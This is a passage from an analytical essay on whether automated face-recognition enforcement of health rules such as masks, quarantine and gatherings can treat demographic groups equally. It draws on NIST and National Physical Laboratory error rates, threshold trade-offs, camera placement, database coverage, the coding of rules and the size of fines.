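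Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. By the summer, the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts with no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare with a watchlist of about 2,000 people. It cannot show whether the system still recognises Black people more often than others, because nobody knows who on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert.

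### Why the errors differ between groups

Training images are one cause of the differences in error rates between groups. A network trained on few images of East Asian women learns to distinguish them poorly and produces similar templates for different women. The best evidence is Grother and colleagues' finding that a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, while most other algorithms had high ones. The obvious explanation is that the Chinese developers trained on a different mix of faces, but nobody has published their training data in enough detail to confirm this.

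In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, Leslie (2020) writes that until recently almost all large collections of face images contained too many white men and too few women and people of colour. A developer can also overtrain software on Black faces, which Wilding and Booth give as one possible reason for the Essex result.

The software also tends to rate people of the same race, sex and age as more similar than people chosen at random. In the laboratory's searches, most false matches were with someone from the same group as the person in the picture. A group's risk of false matches therefore depends partly on how many of its members are on file. Better cameras do little to prevent these errors, which NIST finds occur even with pristine photographs.

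Missed matches, by contrast, depend heavily on the quality of the picture. An underexposed photograph loses detail in dark skin, and an overexposed one loses it in pale skin. Leslie traces part of the problem to the chemistry of photographic film, which manufacturers designed to capture light skin, and argues that the same priorities carried over into digital cameras. A camera that isn't adjusted for a person's height also photographs very tall and very short people at an awkward angle. Street cameras mounted for adults would presumably do the same with children.

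This may explain why NIST's mugshots and border pictures gave such different results. Police photographers use a standard set-up designed to produce good images of people of all races, and the software missed Black Americans no more often than white Americans. Border officers have less time and less control over the light, and the software missed people from Africa and the Caribbean more often in border pictures.

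Low-quality images in the database can also cause false matches. Essex Police recorded four false alerts in its first 76 deployments and blamed all of them on such images. The supplier has since set the software to reject low-quality images.

### Faces in masks

In July 2020, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka published NIST's first test of face recognition on masked faces. They digitally added masks to photographs and tested whether 89 pre-pandemic algorithms could match them to unmasked photographs of the same people. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of pairs without masks and about 5% with the masks added. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20 to 50% of the masked photographs.

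The software made more errors when the mask covered more of the nose, and more with black masks than with light blue ones. False matches did not rise, and for many algorithms they fell slightly. A mask was therefore more likely to make the software fail to recognise someone than to make it mistake them for somebody else.

By the end of 2020, some developers had already cut their errors on masked faces to a tenth of what they had been, and the best algorithms failed on 2.4 to 5% of pairs. But NIST found that most algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches when both pictures showed a mask as when the face in the stored picture was bare. A health authority would face this problem if it built a quarantine watchlist from pictures of arriving passengers in their masks.

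These figures cover everyone together, so they do not show whether masks affect some groups more than others. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of still photographs do not show this either, because every picture had to include the whole face. There is still reason to expect some difference, because a mask lowers the similarity score between two pictures of the same person, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold.

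Idemia's software found everyone at thresholds up to 3,981. When the testers raised the threshold until the software found only 90% of people overall, it found 97.2% of Asian men but 82.0% of Black women. If masks lowered everyone's scores by a similar amount, they could cause a similar gap that does not appear with clear photographs. The actual effect might be larger or smaller, because a mask hides some features completely and leaves others uncovered.

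These problems mainly affect quarantine watchlists, because a system that fines people for not wearing masks mostly has to identify bare faces. The exception is someone who wears a mask below the nose, which many rules also forbid.

### When the best software treats groups alike

Supporters of face recognition can fairly say that much of the criticism concerns old software. In slides about NIST's tests, Patrick Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Algorithms from Idemia (2024) and Paravision (2025) matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

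Policing Insight adds that people are poor at this task too, with error rates of up to 32.5% on one standard face-matching test and 34% on another. The comparison is useful where a person would otherwise scan a crowd for wanted faces. It is less useful for mask rules, because an officer who stops somebody on a platform can ask for their name instead of having to recognise them.

The same article puts the accuracy of the British police's search software at 99%, but the Cognitec results show why such a figure is not enough. At a threshold of 0.8, the software finds 99% of the people on file but also returns a false match in one in ten searches for Black women who are not on file.

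Idemia's result is a much better basis for the reply because it covers both kinds of error. The test produced no false matches in about 590 searches for Black women who were not on file, but even if the searches were independent, the true rate could be as high as one in 200. The uncertainty is somewhat greater because each woman appeared in about ten pictures, so the searches were not quite independent. Still, an operator who chose a threshold of 3,500 would have a comfortable margin above the highest wrong score.

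A register of most of the population would use up some of that margin. In the laboratory's results, the false positive rate halves with roughly every 140 points on Idemia's scale, so offsetting a hundredfold increase in the database, to 18 million images, would take about 930 points. The threshold would then be about 4,000 for a false positive rate of about one in 4,000, and about 4,900 for one in 400,000. At a threshold of 6,040, higher than either, the software still recognised 97.9% of Black women and 99.7% of Black men. This is a rough extrapolation, and a national register would also contain people's siblings and identical twins. But it suggests that the best software could still be accurate with a database of that size if the pictures are good.

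Good pictures are the hardest condition for a city to meet. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most showed them facing the camera. A camera on a station ceiling will often film faces from above, in bad light and in far less detail. Idemia's software got its perfect score on still photographs. Corsight's software, used with live cameras in Chelmsford, recognised only half of the people it was meant to find.

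The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test claims only that the software has settings at which there is no significant variation between groups. An operator has to find those settings and keep to them, and they can change with the cameras, the database and software updates. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test the algorithm they use on the pictures they have. For health rules, that would mean testing it on the city's street cameras, with and without masks, and on enough people from each group to detect a difference.

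## How unequal error rates become unequal fines

The share of each group that is fined depends on the software's error rates, but also on how many faces the city stores, how many people pass the cameras, how rare the offence is and which threshold the operator picks. Invented round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Four chances multiplied

A fine also has to survive any review or appeal. Multiplying the earlier three chances (of being filmed, noticed and correctly named) by this one, $u$, gives

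$$P(\text{fine}\mid\text{breach})=c\times d\times r\times u$$

Suppose the cameras film every breach, the software detects them all and nobody wins an appeal. If the face search identifies 60% of rule-breakers in one group and 45% in another, 1,000 breaches by each group lead to 600 fines for the first group and 450 for the second.

Small gaps at each step can compound into a large one. If one group's chance is 10% higher at each of the four steps, its members are 46% more likely to be fined. Gaps can also cancel out. If cameras film one group a third more often but the search recognises its members a quarter less often, the two groups receive equal numbers of fines.

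The totals can also be equal when some notices name the wrong person. The search fails to identify the right person for 550 of the second group's breaches. Suppose it returns nobody for 400 of them and a stranger for the other 150. The city then sends 600 notices for each group, but a quarter of those for the second group go to innocent people. Most of these people probably belong to the second group too, because false matches are usually between members of the same group.

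After ten breaches, the chance of at least one fine is over 99% in both groups, but the average number of fines is still 6 in one group and 4.5 in the other. These figures assume that the result of each search is independent of the others. In practice, someone with a poor photograph on file may escape a fine every time.

### What a larger database does

If a tourist's photograph is not on file, any match is wrong. The chance of a wrong match, from the earlier formula, is about $1-(1-f)^N$, where $f$ is the false match rate and $N$ is the number of stored images. When this chance is small, it is close to $N\times f$, an approximation given in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*.

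| Chance that two strangers match | 2,500 images | 100,000 images | 1 million images | 10 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0025% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.025% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.25% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |

Suppose the last two rows describe two groups of tourists. With a quarantine watchlist of 2,500 people, both groups' risks are small, but one is ten times the other. With a million images, the risks are 9.5% and 63%. With ten million, the ratio falls to 1.6, but only because most people in both groups match somebody.

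The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that every stored face is equally likely to cause a false match. Neither assumption holds for real faces, since a tourist whose brother is in the database is far more likely to be falsely matched than one with no relatives there. Such clustering tends to make the average risk lower than the formula gives and to concentrate it on fewer people. The formula also does not fit some search software. According to NIST, some of this software adjusts its scores so that the false positive rate stays flat as the database grows, which also reduces the differences between groups.

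It also matters who is in the database. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, extend the formula to a person from group $x$ and a database that also contains group $y$:

$$P_x=1-(1-f_{xx})^{N_x}(1-f_{xy})^{N_y}$$

Here $f_{xx}$ is the chance of a false match between two people in group $x$, $f_{xy}$ is the chance of a false match between a person in group $x$ and a person in group $y$, and $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of people on file from each group. Suppose the software is equally accurate for both groups, with a false-match chance of 1 in 10 million within each group and 1 in 100 million across them. If 90% of a million stored images show people in group $x$ and the rest show people in group $y$, a tourist from group $x$ has an 8.7% risk of a wrong match, and a tourist from group $y$ has a 1.9% risk.

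Drozdowski and colleagues tested the idea with ArcFace on photographs of about 13,000 people. In one-to-one comparisons, the software falsely matched women almost four times as often as men. But in searches of a database that was 90% male, men had the higher false positive rate. The formula somewhat overestimated the rates but predicted the ratio between the sexes very closely. By the same logic, a quarantine watchlist made up mainly of travellers from one country would raise the risk of a false match for residents who share their ancestry, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

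Face recognition also identifies people on file less accurately as the database grows. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research on this effect. A larger database contains closer lookalikes, so the highest score for a stranger's photograph rises while the score for the person's own photograph stays about the same. In one of those studies, with databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the database doubled in size.

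### Rare offenders and common false alerts

Suppose a million people pass the cameras in a week and 20 of them are breaking quarantine. The software recognises half of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. The police then get 10 right alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so most alerts are wrong even though the software rarely flags an innocent person.

Now suppose that a tenth of the passers-by belong to a group with ten times that false positive rate. The group receives 100 false alerts, and everyone else receives 90. If two of the 20 quarantine breakers belong to this group, and the software recognises one of them and nine of the other 18, then 1 of the 101 alerts about the group is correct, compared with 9 of the 99 about everyone else.

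London's police have had a far lower rate of false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert in a Croydon pilot in which more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the pilot led to 173 arrests. At Croydon's rate, the million passers-by in the first example would set off about two false alerts, and 10 of 12 alerts would be correct.

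But a low false alert rate is not enough to make the cameras useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial, also with one false match, and made no arrests directly from the technology. A health authority could get the same result if most people on its watchlist stayed at home, although it might then conclude that the cameras had kept them there.

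False alerts can also fall heavily on one group in practice. The Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. If everyone scanned ran the same risk, eight or more of the ten would be Black about once in 2,400 such years if a quarter of the people scanned were Black, and about once in 18 if half were. Without knowing the racial mix of the people scanned, it is hard to say how strong this evidence is. The mix of people on the watchlists could also explain part of the imbalance.

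### One threshold and two kinds of error

A single threshold can equalise the true positive rate across groups but leave the false positive rate unequal. At a threshold of 0.8, the old Police National Database software recognised about 99% of people in every ethnic group but made far more false matches for Asian and Black people than for white people.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the term "equalized odds" for a system in which both error rates are the same in every group. It plots a curve for each group, showing how the two rates change together as the threshold moves. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise both rates only where the groups' curves meet.

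For the old police software, the curves nearly meet at lenient settings. The National Physical Laboratory's figures imply that thresholds of 0.75 for white women, 0.8 for Asian women and roughly 0.83 for Black women would give all three groups a false positive rate of about 3% and a recognition rate of about 99%. At those rates, the software seems able to tell Black women apart about as well as white women, but it gives Black women higher similarity scores.

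No city could issue fines with a false positive rate of 3%. At a rate of 0.1%, the software would still recognise 98.6% of white women, though that rate is probably based on a single false match. To reach the same rate for Black women, the threshold would have to be well above 0.85, and at 0.9 the software recognises only 90.1% of them. At strict settings the curves for the two groups separate, so giving each group its own threshold is no longer enough to equalise their error rates.

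Hardt and colleagues would equalise the error rates by randomising some decisions. Suppose the software recognises 90% of group A with a false positive rate of 0.12%, but at its best comparable setting it recognises only 75% of group B, with a rate of 0.10%. If the city randomly discards one in six alerts about group A, both groups end up at 75% and 0.10%. Nobody in group B is better off, and out of every 1,000 breaches by group A, the city ignores 150 that it could have fined. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in letting the worst-served group set the standard, because it gives developers a reason to improve the software for that group.

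*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points to a difficulty with this remedy. The odds in the draw depend on a person's group, so rule-breakers do not all face the same odds, and people in one group cannot get the odds offered to another.

Even without the draw, separate thresholds require test data for each group and a way to know each passer-by's group before the search. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) judges both requirements impractical for most uses. A street camera system would have to estimate each person's race and sex, and some estimates would be wrong. The categories also do not fit everyone. The laboratory's 401 volunteers included 24 of mixed or other ethnicity, and its published tables give no separate rates for them.

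Drozdowski and colleagues suggest thresholds that depend on the groups of both people being compared. A city might use only the group of the person on file, if its register records that, to avoid guessing the group of a stranger. But it would still apply different standards of evidence by race, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to treat everyone alike. ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for measuring these differences, recommends one threshold for all groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows it and strongly discourages fairness scores based on separate thresholds, because such scores make software look fairer than it is.

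People may also want an alert to be equally trustworthy whoever it concerns. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a closely related limit. A risk score cannot mean the same probability in two groups and also be balanced between them on both kinds of error, unless the groups have the same rate of the outcome or the prediction is perfect. The same difficulty arose in the careful and careless districts, where equal error rates made one district's fines much less reliable.

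Perfect prediction removes all of these conflicts, and Idemia's software achieved it on good photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's test. A city with software and pictures that good would hardly ever have to choose between two kinds of fairness.

### Who pays for each error

A false match harms the passer-by when police respond to an alert by stopping someone, but when a computer posts a fine, it harms the person on file whom the passer-by resembles. The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false alert can wrongly record that someone on a watchlist was at the camera. Under a quarantine order, being there is the offence, so a man who stayed home for the whole fortnight could be fined because his lookalike walked past the camera.

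The tourist from the database calculation therefore never receives the wrong fine. With a million images and a 1 in 10 million chance that two strangers match, a million searches for tourists' faces would produce about 95,000 wrong matches, or nearly one for every ten people on file. Each person's risk depends on how many people who look like them pass the cameras.

In the laboratory's test of the old police software, at a threshold of 0.7 and with equal numbers of searches for each of six groups, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, and white men made up 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The database held about the same number of images of each group, so a white man on file was now more likely than a Black woman to be wrongly returned, even though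 the software was the same. The laboratory concludes that who is searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

A missed match rarely harms the person in the picture, who avoids a fine. It instead disadvantages rule-breakers in groups that the software recognises well, such as those who received 600 fines when the other group received 450 for the same number of breaches. Van den Haag would say that they have no complaint, because they deserved all 600. If software makes more false matches and more missed matches for one group, its innocent members suffer while its rule-breakers benefit. The benefit does not compensate for the harm, because it goes to different people.

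The laboratory considers false alerts generally more serious than missed matches. A city that agreed could try to equalise only the false positive rate, which would require a separate threshold for each group but no random draw. Or it could set one threshold for everybody, high enough to make false matches negligible even in the worst-affected group. The second option protects innocent people without sorting anyone by race, but rule-breakers in some groups would still be fined more often than those in others, and more breaches would go unpunished.

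## Where the cameras are, who is on file, how rules are coded and what a fine costs

If software recognised everyone on file and never mistook one person for another, premise 4 would be true, but the fines could still be unequal. Cameras film only some places (premise 2), programmers have to turn the rule into code (premise 3), and the same fine is harder for some people to pay than for others (premise 5). The software also couldn't name anyone whose photograph the city doesn't have.

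### Cameras in American cities

In spring 2021, more than 7,000 volunteers recorded the cameras they found at every road junction in New York. Amnesty International's *Inside the NYPD's Surveillance Machine* reports a total of more than 25,500 public and private cameras. In the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, cameras suitable for face recognition were more concentrated where a larger share of residents were not white. Across the city, exposure to face recognition was greatest where police carried out the most stop-and-frisk searches.

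Amnesty International campaigns for a ban on face recognition, and its map shows cameras whose images could be searched with the software, which may be many more than the police actually use for face recognition. Amnesty reports no link between camera locations and race in Manhattan or Staten Island. According to a reply published in The Hill, victims of violent crime in New York are overwhelmingly people of colour, which would give the police a reason to concentrate on the same neighbourhoods.

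*Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) found a similar pattern in ten American cities by a different method. The researchers picked 100,000 random points on each city's roads, ran a camera detector on a street-level photograph from each point, and had people check every detection. Cameras appeared in about 0.2% of the photographs from neighbourhoods where 10% of residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and in 0.38% where half did. The rate levelled off once the minority share passed about 60%. Commercial, industrial and mixed-use streets had more cameras than residential ones, but the link with race remained after the researchers allowed for this, and they could not explain it.

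The method misses many cameras. Its estimate for New York is 10,100, less than half the number the volunteers counted at junctions alone. It also doesn't show who owns a camera or whether it works, and a city might have no right to the footage from a shop's camera.

The two studies also do not show how often cameras film the residents themselves, because people pass cameras away from home too. In the school debating game, Adam and Lauradoux say the out-of-town group makes many trips into the city. Its members have no cameras near their homes, but they may pass more cameras in a week than a pensioner who lives in the centre and rarely goes out.

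### London's vans

London's Metropolitan Police mostly use vans for live face recognition, so they choose where to put the cameras for each deployment. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how the force finds the crime hotspots that account for most deployments. It divides the map into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes there over three years, how harmful they were and the number of days on which they happened. Each score also takes account of the neighbouring hexagons. A hotspot is a place where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its police district.

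Because hotspots are ranked within each district, even a quiet part of London has some. But the definition doesn't determine how often a van visits each one. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 75 deployments in Westminster since 2020, 55 in Croydon and one in Barnet. Local politics doesn't reliably explain the differences. Islington's council voted against the technology in July 2024, and South West Londoner reports that the borough had no deployments in 2025. Newham's council passed a similar motion in January 2023, but the police have since deployed the technology there 31 times.

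Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, also compares deployments with the ethnic mix of each ward. In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments were in wards with a smaller share of white residents than the London average. An earlier London Assembly press release, *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place* (2025), reports that 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 (51%) were in areas with an above-average share of Black residents, though the locations were approximate.

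Neither comparison gives the share of Londoners who live in such areas, so it is hard to say how uneven the deployments are. The 2025 figure of 63% is better evidence of a tilt towards these areas than the 51%. Residents are also an imperfect guide to who walks past the cameras, especially in Westminster, which draws visitors from all over the city. In the court case, the claimants' barrister suggested that the policy could lead to more deployments in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges thought he had barely argued the point and did not accept it.

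The Metropolitan Police acknowledges that it concentrates on some areas. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) presents this as a way to protect the places with the most crime, and South West Londoner reports the force's view that hotspots often overlap with deprived communities. Officers have told Garbett that, despite a common worry, arrests at a van don't push up an area's crime figures and so bring the van back, because the figures count crimes committed in the area rather than arrests made there.

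Placing cameras in high-crime areas may be a sensible way to look for wanted criminals, but it is a poor way to enforce health rules equally, because a street with many thefts is not necessarily one where people infect each other. If a city used its crime cameras to issue mask fines, people in high-crime areas would be more likely than others to be fined for the same violation, for reasons unrelated to the disease. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the government will pay for 40 more facial recognition vans, intended for high-crime areas across the country. Computer Weekly reports that London's police plan to mount cameras on lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, and to move them as new hotspots emerge.

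For now, London's deployments have limited reach. The first five in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) averaged about five hours each. At that length, the 231 deployments in 2025 would equal one site running nonstop for about 48 days. Holgate and Farbey cite a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission who analysed 130 deployments. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and a deployment typically found 0.06% of them, or about nine people. If each deployment were an independent draw from the same list, a year at the 2025 pace would find only about 13% of the people on it.

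The court also heard estimates of how much of London the policy opens to the cameras. The police estimated that hotspots cover 25% of the city, and that the parts of hotspots where a camera could physically go cover 7.6%. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research instructed by the claimants, first estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of the city, then 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The judges found that his figures did not help them decide whether the policy was lawful. Much of the gap between the two sides' estimates comes from what they counted. Most of a city's land is buildings, gardens and water, so the police could have access to a large share of its streets but only a small share of its area.

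### Breaches in private

Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on face recognition, told the court that the police have no legal authority to put cameras in people's homes or back gardens. Few people would want cameras there, but this limit means that cameras, like police patrols, would miss guests in a family's garden.

A family with a garden might hold eight forbidden gatherings at home and two in public places, while a family in a flat holds two at home and eight in public places. If cameras film half of all public gatherings, they catch the first family once and the second four times. Doubling the cameras so that they film every public gathering would raise those counts to two and eight, so the second family would still be four times as likely to be fined for any one gathering.

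Adding cameras therefore can't make enforcement of this rule equal, however well the city spreads them. Premise 2 is more plausible for masks, because mask rules mostly apply in shops, stations and buses, where having a garden doesn't help people avoid cameras. If a transport operator filmed every station entrance, all its passengers would have much the same chance of being caught. People who drive to work would mostly avoid the cameras, but they would also have fewer occasions to break the rule. A city that can't film everywhere could choose sites at random each day, which is easy with vans. This would even out the risk between streets over time, but it wouldn't focus on the places where breaches do the most harm.

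### Who is on file

No ordinary government collection of photographs includes everyone, and each leaves out different people:

| Collection | Likely to be over-represented | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Passports | People who can afford to travel abroad | People who have never travelled, residents with foreign passports |
| Driving licences | Adults who own cars | Children, people whose disability stops them driving, people who can't afford to learn |
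| Custody photographs | People and neighbourhoods that the police pay most attention to | Most people who have never been arrested |
| Quarantine list | Travellers, people who take tests or see a doctor | Infected people who never took a test |

Mask fines that relied on passport photographs would miss many of the poorest residents, who are less likely to have a passport. Using custody photographs instead would probably mean that the poorest were fined disproportionately. According to POST, the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, fewer than the 19 million custody photographs that Wilding and Boffey reported. Even if each record showed a different person, the database would cover only about a quarter of the British population. A shop assistant who had never been arrested could keep going without a mask and never be fined, while a colleague with an old arrest was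 fined every time.

Past policing would affect who is on file. South West Londoner cites Home Office figures showing that police searched Black people 4.5 times as often as white people in 2022/23. A search is not an arrest, so the database may not be unbalanced to the same degree. But if 30% of one group and 10% of another were on file, the first group would be three times as likely to be fined for the same breach, even with perfect software and evenly spread cameras. The photographs would therefore carry over some of the officers' prejudices that a city might adopt face recognition to avoid.

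Combining passport and driving-licence photos would still leave some adults off file. Suppose that 15% of adults have no passport and 25% have no driving licence. If the two were unrelated, fewer than 4% would have neither. The actual share would be higher, because the same people often lack both documents, which cost money and are of little use to someone who is housebound. The city could not fine people with neither document unless it registered everyone's face or sent officers to ask for names.

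A quarantine list should include everyone who is under an order. One difficulty is children. Moscow's quarantine rules applied to whole households, so a list that treated family members alike would have needed photographs of many children. By contrast, Garbett cites figures from Liberty Investigates showing that the Metropolitan Police's watchlists included an average of 105 people under 18, well under 1% of the names. A greater difficulty is that someone who suspects she is infected can stay off the list by avoiding tests and doctors.

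### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Premise 3 is that the system applies one rule to everyone. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti chose a speed limit for an experiment in automatic enforcement because it is about as simple as a rule can be. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

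The Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes an experiment in which researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Working separately, each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets, using the speeds a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute. The programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same journey.

The programmers knew the speeds but had to decide what counted as one offence. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reprints the questions they faced. Is each reading above the limit a separate offence, or is an unbroken run of them a single one? Should a longer run bring a heavier penalty? A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces these questions, because he takes one reading and writes one ticket.

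The number of tickets a driver gets can depend heavily on how the rule is coded. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver exceeds the limit on six stretches of road for 100 seconds each. A program that tickets every reading issues 600 tickets, one that tickets every stretch issues six, and one that allows a single ticket per journey issues one. A program that allows a 5 mph margin issues none if the driver was never more than 5 mph over. According to Slashdot, someone who often drives slightly too fast may break the law dozens of times in an hour in town, but is unlikely to get more than one ticket from the police.

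Mask rules raise the same problem. The prototype by Khan and colleagues checks every face in every frame, so a program built on it would need a way to determine when one offence ends and the next begins. It would also need rules on whether a mask below the nose counts and how long a passenger may lower it to drink. For distancing, someone would have to decide how many seconds two people may stand too close before it becomes an offence.

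Any of the 52 programs would treat every driver alike if a whole country used it, and in that sense premise 3 is easy to satisfy. But the choice of program can still favour some people. Suppose two passengers go without masks all day, and one passes 12 cameras while the other passes two. If each sighting is an offence, the first gets 12 fines and the second gets two. If the city limits fines to one per person per day, they get one each. Neither rule depends on where people live or what they do for a living, but the first is much harder on people with long commutes.

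### Exceptions and discretion

Health rules are also harder to code than speed limits because of their exceptions. A system could check these against official records, but the records work better for some lives than for others:

| Exception | Record that could show it | People it would wrongly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Same household | Register of addresses | Couples who have just moved in together, children of separated parents |
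| Care | List of care workers | A neighbour or daughter who provides care unpaid |
| Medical | Certificate from a doctor | People without a regular doctor, or who don't want to disclose a condition |
| Work | Employer's permit | Self-employed and casual workers |

A paid carer who helps an old man across the road would pass the check, but his daughter would get a fine for doing the same thing. Her fine would be wrong because the rule allows what she did, even though the software had recognised both women correctly and applied the same code to both. People with informal work or family arrangements would get more of these wrongful fines than others.

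An officer on the spot would probably see what the daughter was doing and leave her alone. Hartzog argues, in Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014), that legislators wrote speed limits on the assumption that people would enforce them with some discretion, and much but not all of the time. If a machine enforces the limit every time, the law becomes stricter than the one they passed. The researchers add that breaking the law is sometimes necessary, and that automation could make this impossible.

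But discretion also gives officers room to act on prejudice, as the speeding citations of Florida's Lyft drivers suggest. An officer who can let people off for good reasons can also let them off because they remind him of his own children. He might accept an explanation from a white carer that he would reject from a Black carer.

These two arguments partly concern different decisions. The first decision is which circumstances should excuse a breach, and the second is whether to apply an excuse to a particular person. Prejudice causes most of its harm in the second. A city can make much of the first decision in advance and in public, for example by allowing anyone to lower a mask for two minutes, or by giving everyone a warning before a first fine. Leniency written into the code would reach people whom an officer might have fined.

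But some leniency is hard to write down. The program could ticket only one speeding driver in four, to imitate the police, but Hot Air asks what the authorities would then tell the family of someone killed by a driver the program had let go. And no list of excuses will cover everything that happens in a street. A more capable AI might judge unusual cases much as a sensible officer does. Schneier's *AI and Microdirectives* imagines a further step, in which the state sends each person instructions on how to obey the law at every moment, and may use any failure to follow them as evidence. Such a system could tell the daughter in advance that she may take her father's arm, but it would have to know who her father is, how ill he is and where they are both going.

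The experiment also shows that automation still involves discretion, since each programmer exercised a good deal of it. But that discretion moves from many officers to a few people who decide once for everybody. Anyone with access to the code can test it on invented cases and see whom it treats badly, which is impossible with an officer's instincts, but one bad decision affects the whole city. Automatic enforcement therefore works best for a simple rule with few exceptions, such as wearing a mask on a train, and worst for a lockdown that depends on people's reasons for going out.

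### What the same fine costs

A flat fine is harder on people with low incomes, as some of the pupils in the debating game complained. How much harder depends on what people have left after paying for necessities. If one household has €300 a month left after rent and bills and another has €3,000, a €100 fine takes a third of what the first household has left that month and a thirtieth of what the second has.

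Unequal coverage multiplies this difference. The expected burden of breaking a rule, as a share of spare income, is

$$B=P(\text{fine}\mid\text{breach})\times\frac{F}{D}$$

where $F$ is the fine and $D$ is the household's spare income. Suppose the poorer household is the family in the flat, whose chance of a fine was 40% per gathering, and the richer one is the family with the garden, whose chance was 10%. The expected burden is about 13% of a month's spare income for the first family and 0.33% for the second. It is 40 times as great for the poorer family, although the cameras never make a mistake and every fine is for the same amount.

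One reply is to link fines to income. Finland and Germany, among other countries, already set many criminal fines as a number of days' income. A fine of two days' spare income would be €20 for the poorer household and €200 for the richer one. Both would lose the same share of what they have. Whether that hurts them equally depends on how much a euro matters to each. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spare income, a common assumption in economics, the loss is

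$$\log D-\log(D-F)=-\log\left(1-\frac{F}{D}\right)$$

which depends only on the share that the fine takes. But if the poorer family has to skip meals to find its €20 while the richer one postpones a weekend away, even a proportional fine is harder on the poor.

Income-linked fines have practical drawbacks too. The city would have to connect its penalty system to tax records, which would give it more information about each person. Income also doesn't reflect wealth, so a retired landlord with a small pension might pay less than a nurse. Working out a small fine could cost more than the fine itself. Using three or four income bands would avoid some of this cost, but people just above a boundary would pay noticeably more than those just below it.

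Whether equal treatment requires an equal burden depends largely on what the fine is for. If it is a charge for putting others at risk, everyone should pay the same, because an unmasked banker is no more dangerous to other passengers than an unmasked cleaner. If it is meant to punish or deter, a flat fine affects people unequally, because the banker can treat €100 as the price of not wearing a mask and the cleaner can't. Governments generally introduced health fines to make people obey, so the second view fits them better. Much of the appeal of treating people equally is that nobody can buy their way out of the rules, so supporters of automatic fines can call a flat €100 fine equal treatment only in a narrow sense.

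Warnings are a simpler remedy because they burden rich and poor equally, but they don't correct unequal camera coverage. If every recorded breach leads to a fine, the family in the flat can expect its first fine after about 2.5 gatherings and the family with the garden after about 10. If the first recorded breach leads only to a warning, those figures double to about 5 and 20, so the family with the garden can still expect to hold four times as many gatherings before being fined.

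A system that gives each person one warning also has to identify people, to tell a first breach from a second. If most people put on a mask when a camera at the station entrance beeps, the city can get much of the compliance it wants with face detection alone. It would then need neither a reference database nor fines.

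## Objections about policing: wrong matches, human checks and police choices

Premise 6 is that human choices, such as where to set the threshold or what to do about a match, do not reintroduce bias. Police mostly use face recognition to look for criminals rather than people without masks, but they have years of experience making choices similar to those a health authority would face.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

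In March 2024, the National Physical Laboratory gave the Home Office draft findings that the Police National Database's search software might be biased, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer by the policing minister. Police chiefs heard about the findings in September and ministers in October. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which made the bias much smaller. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the increase the following month.

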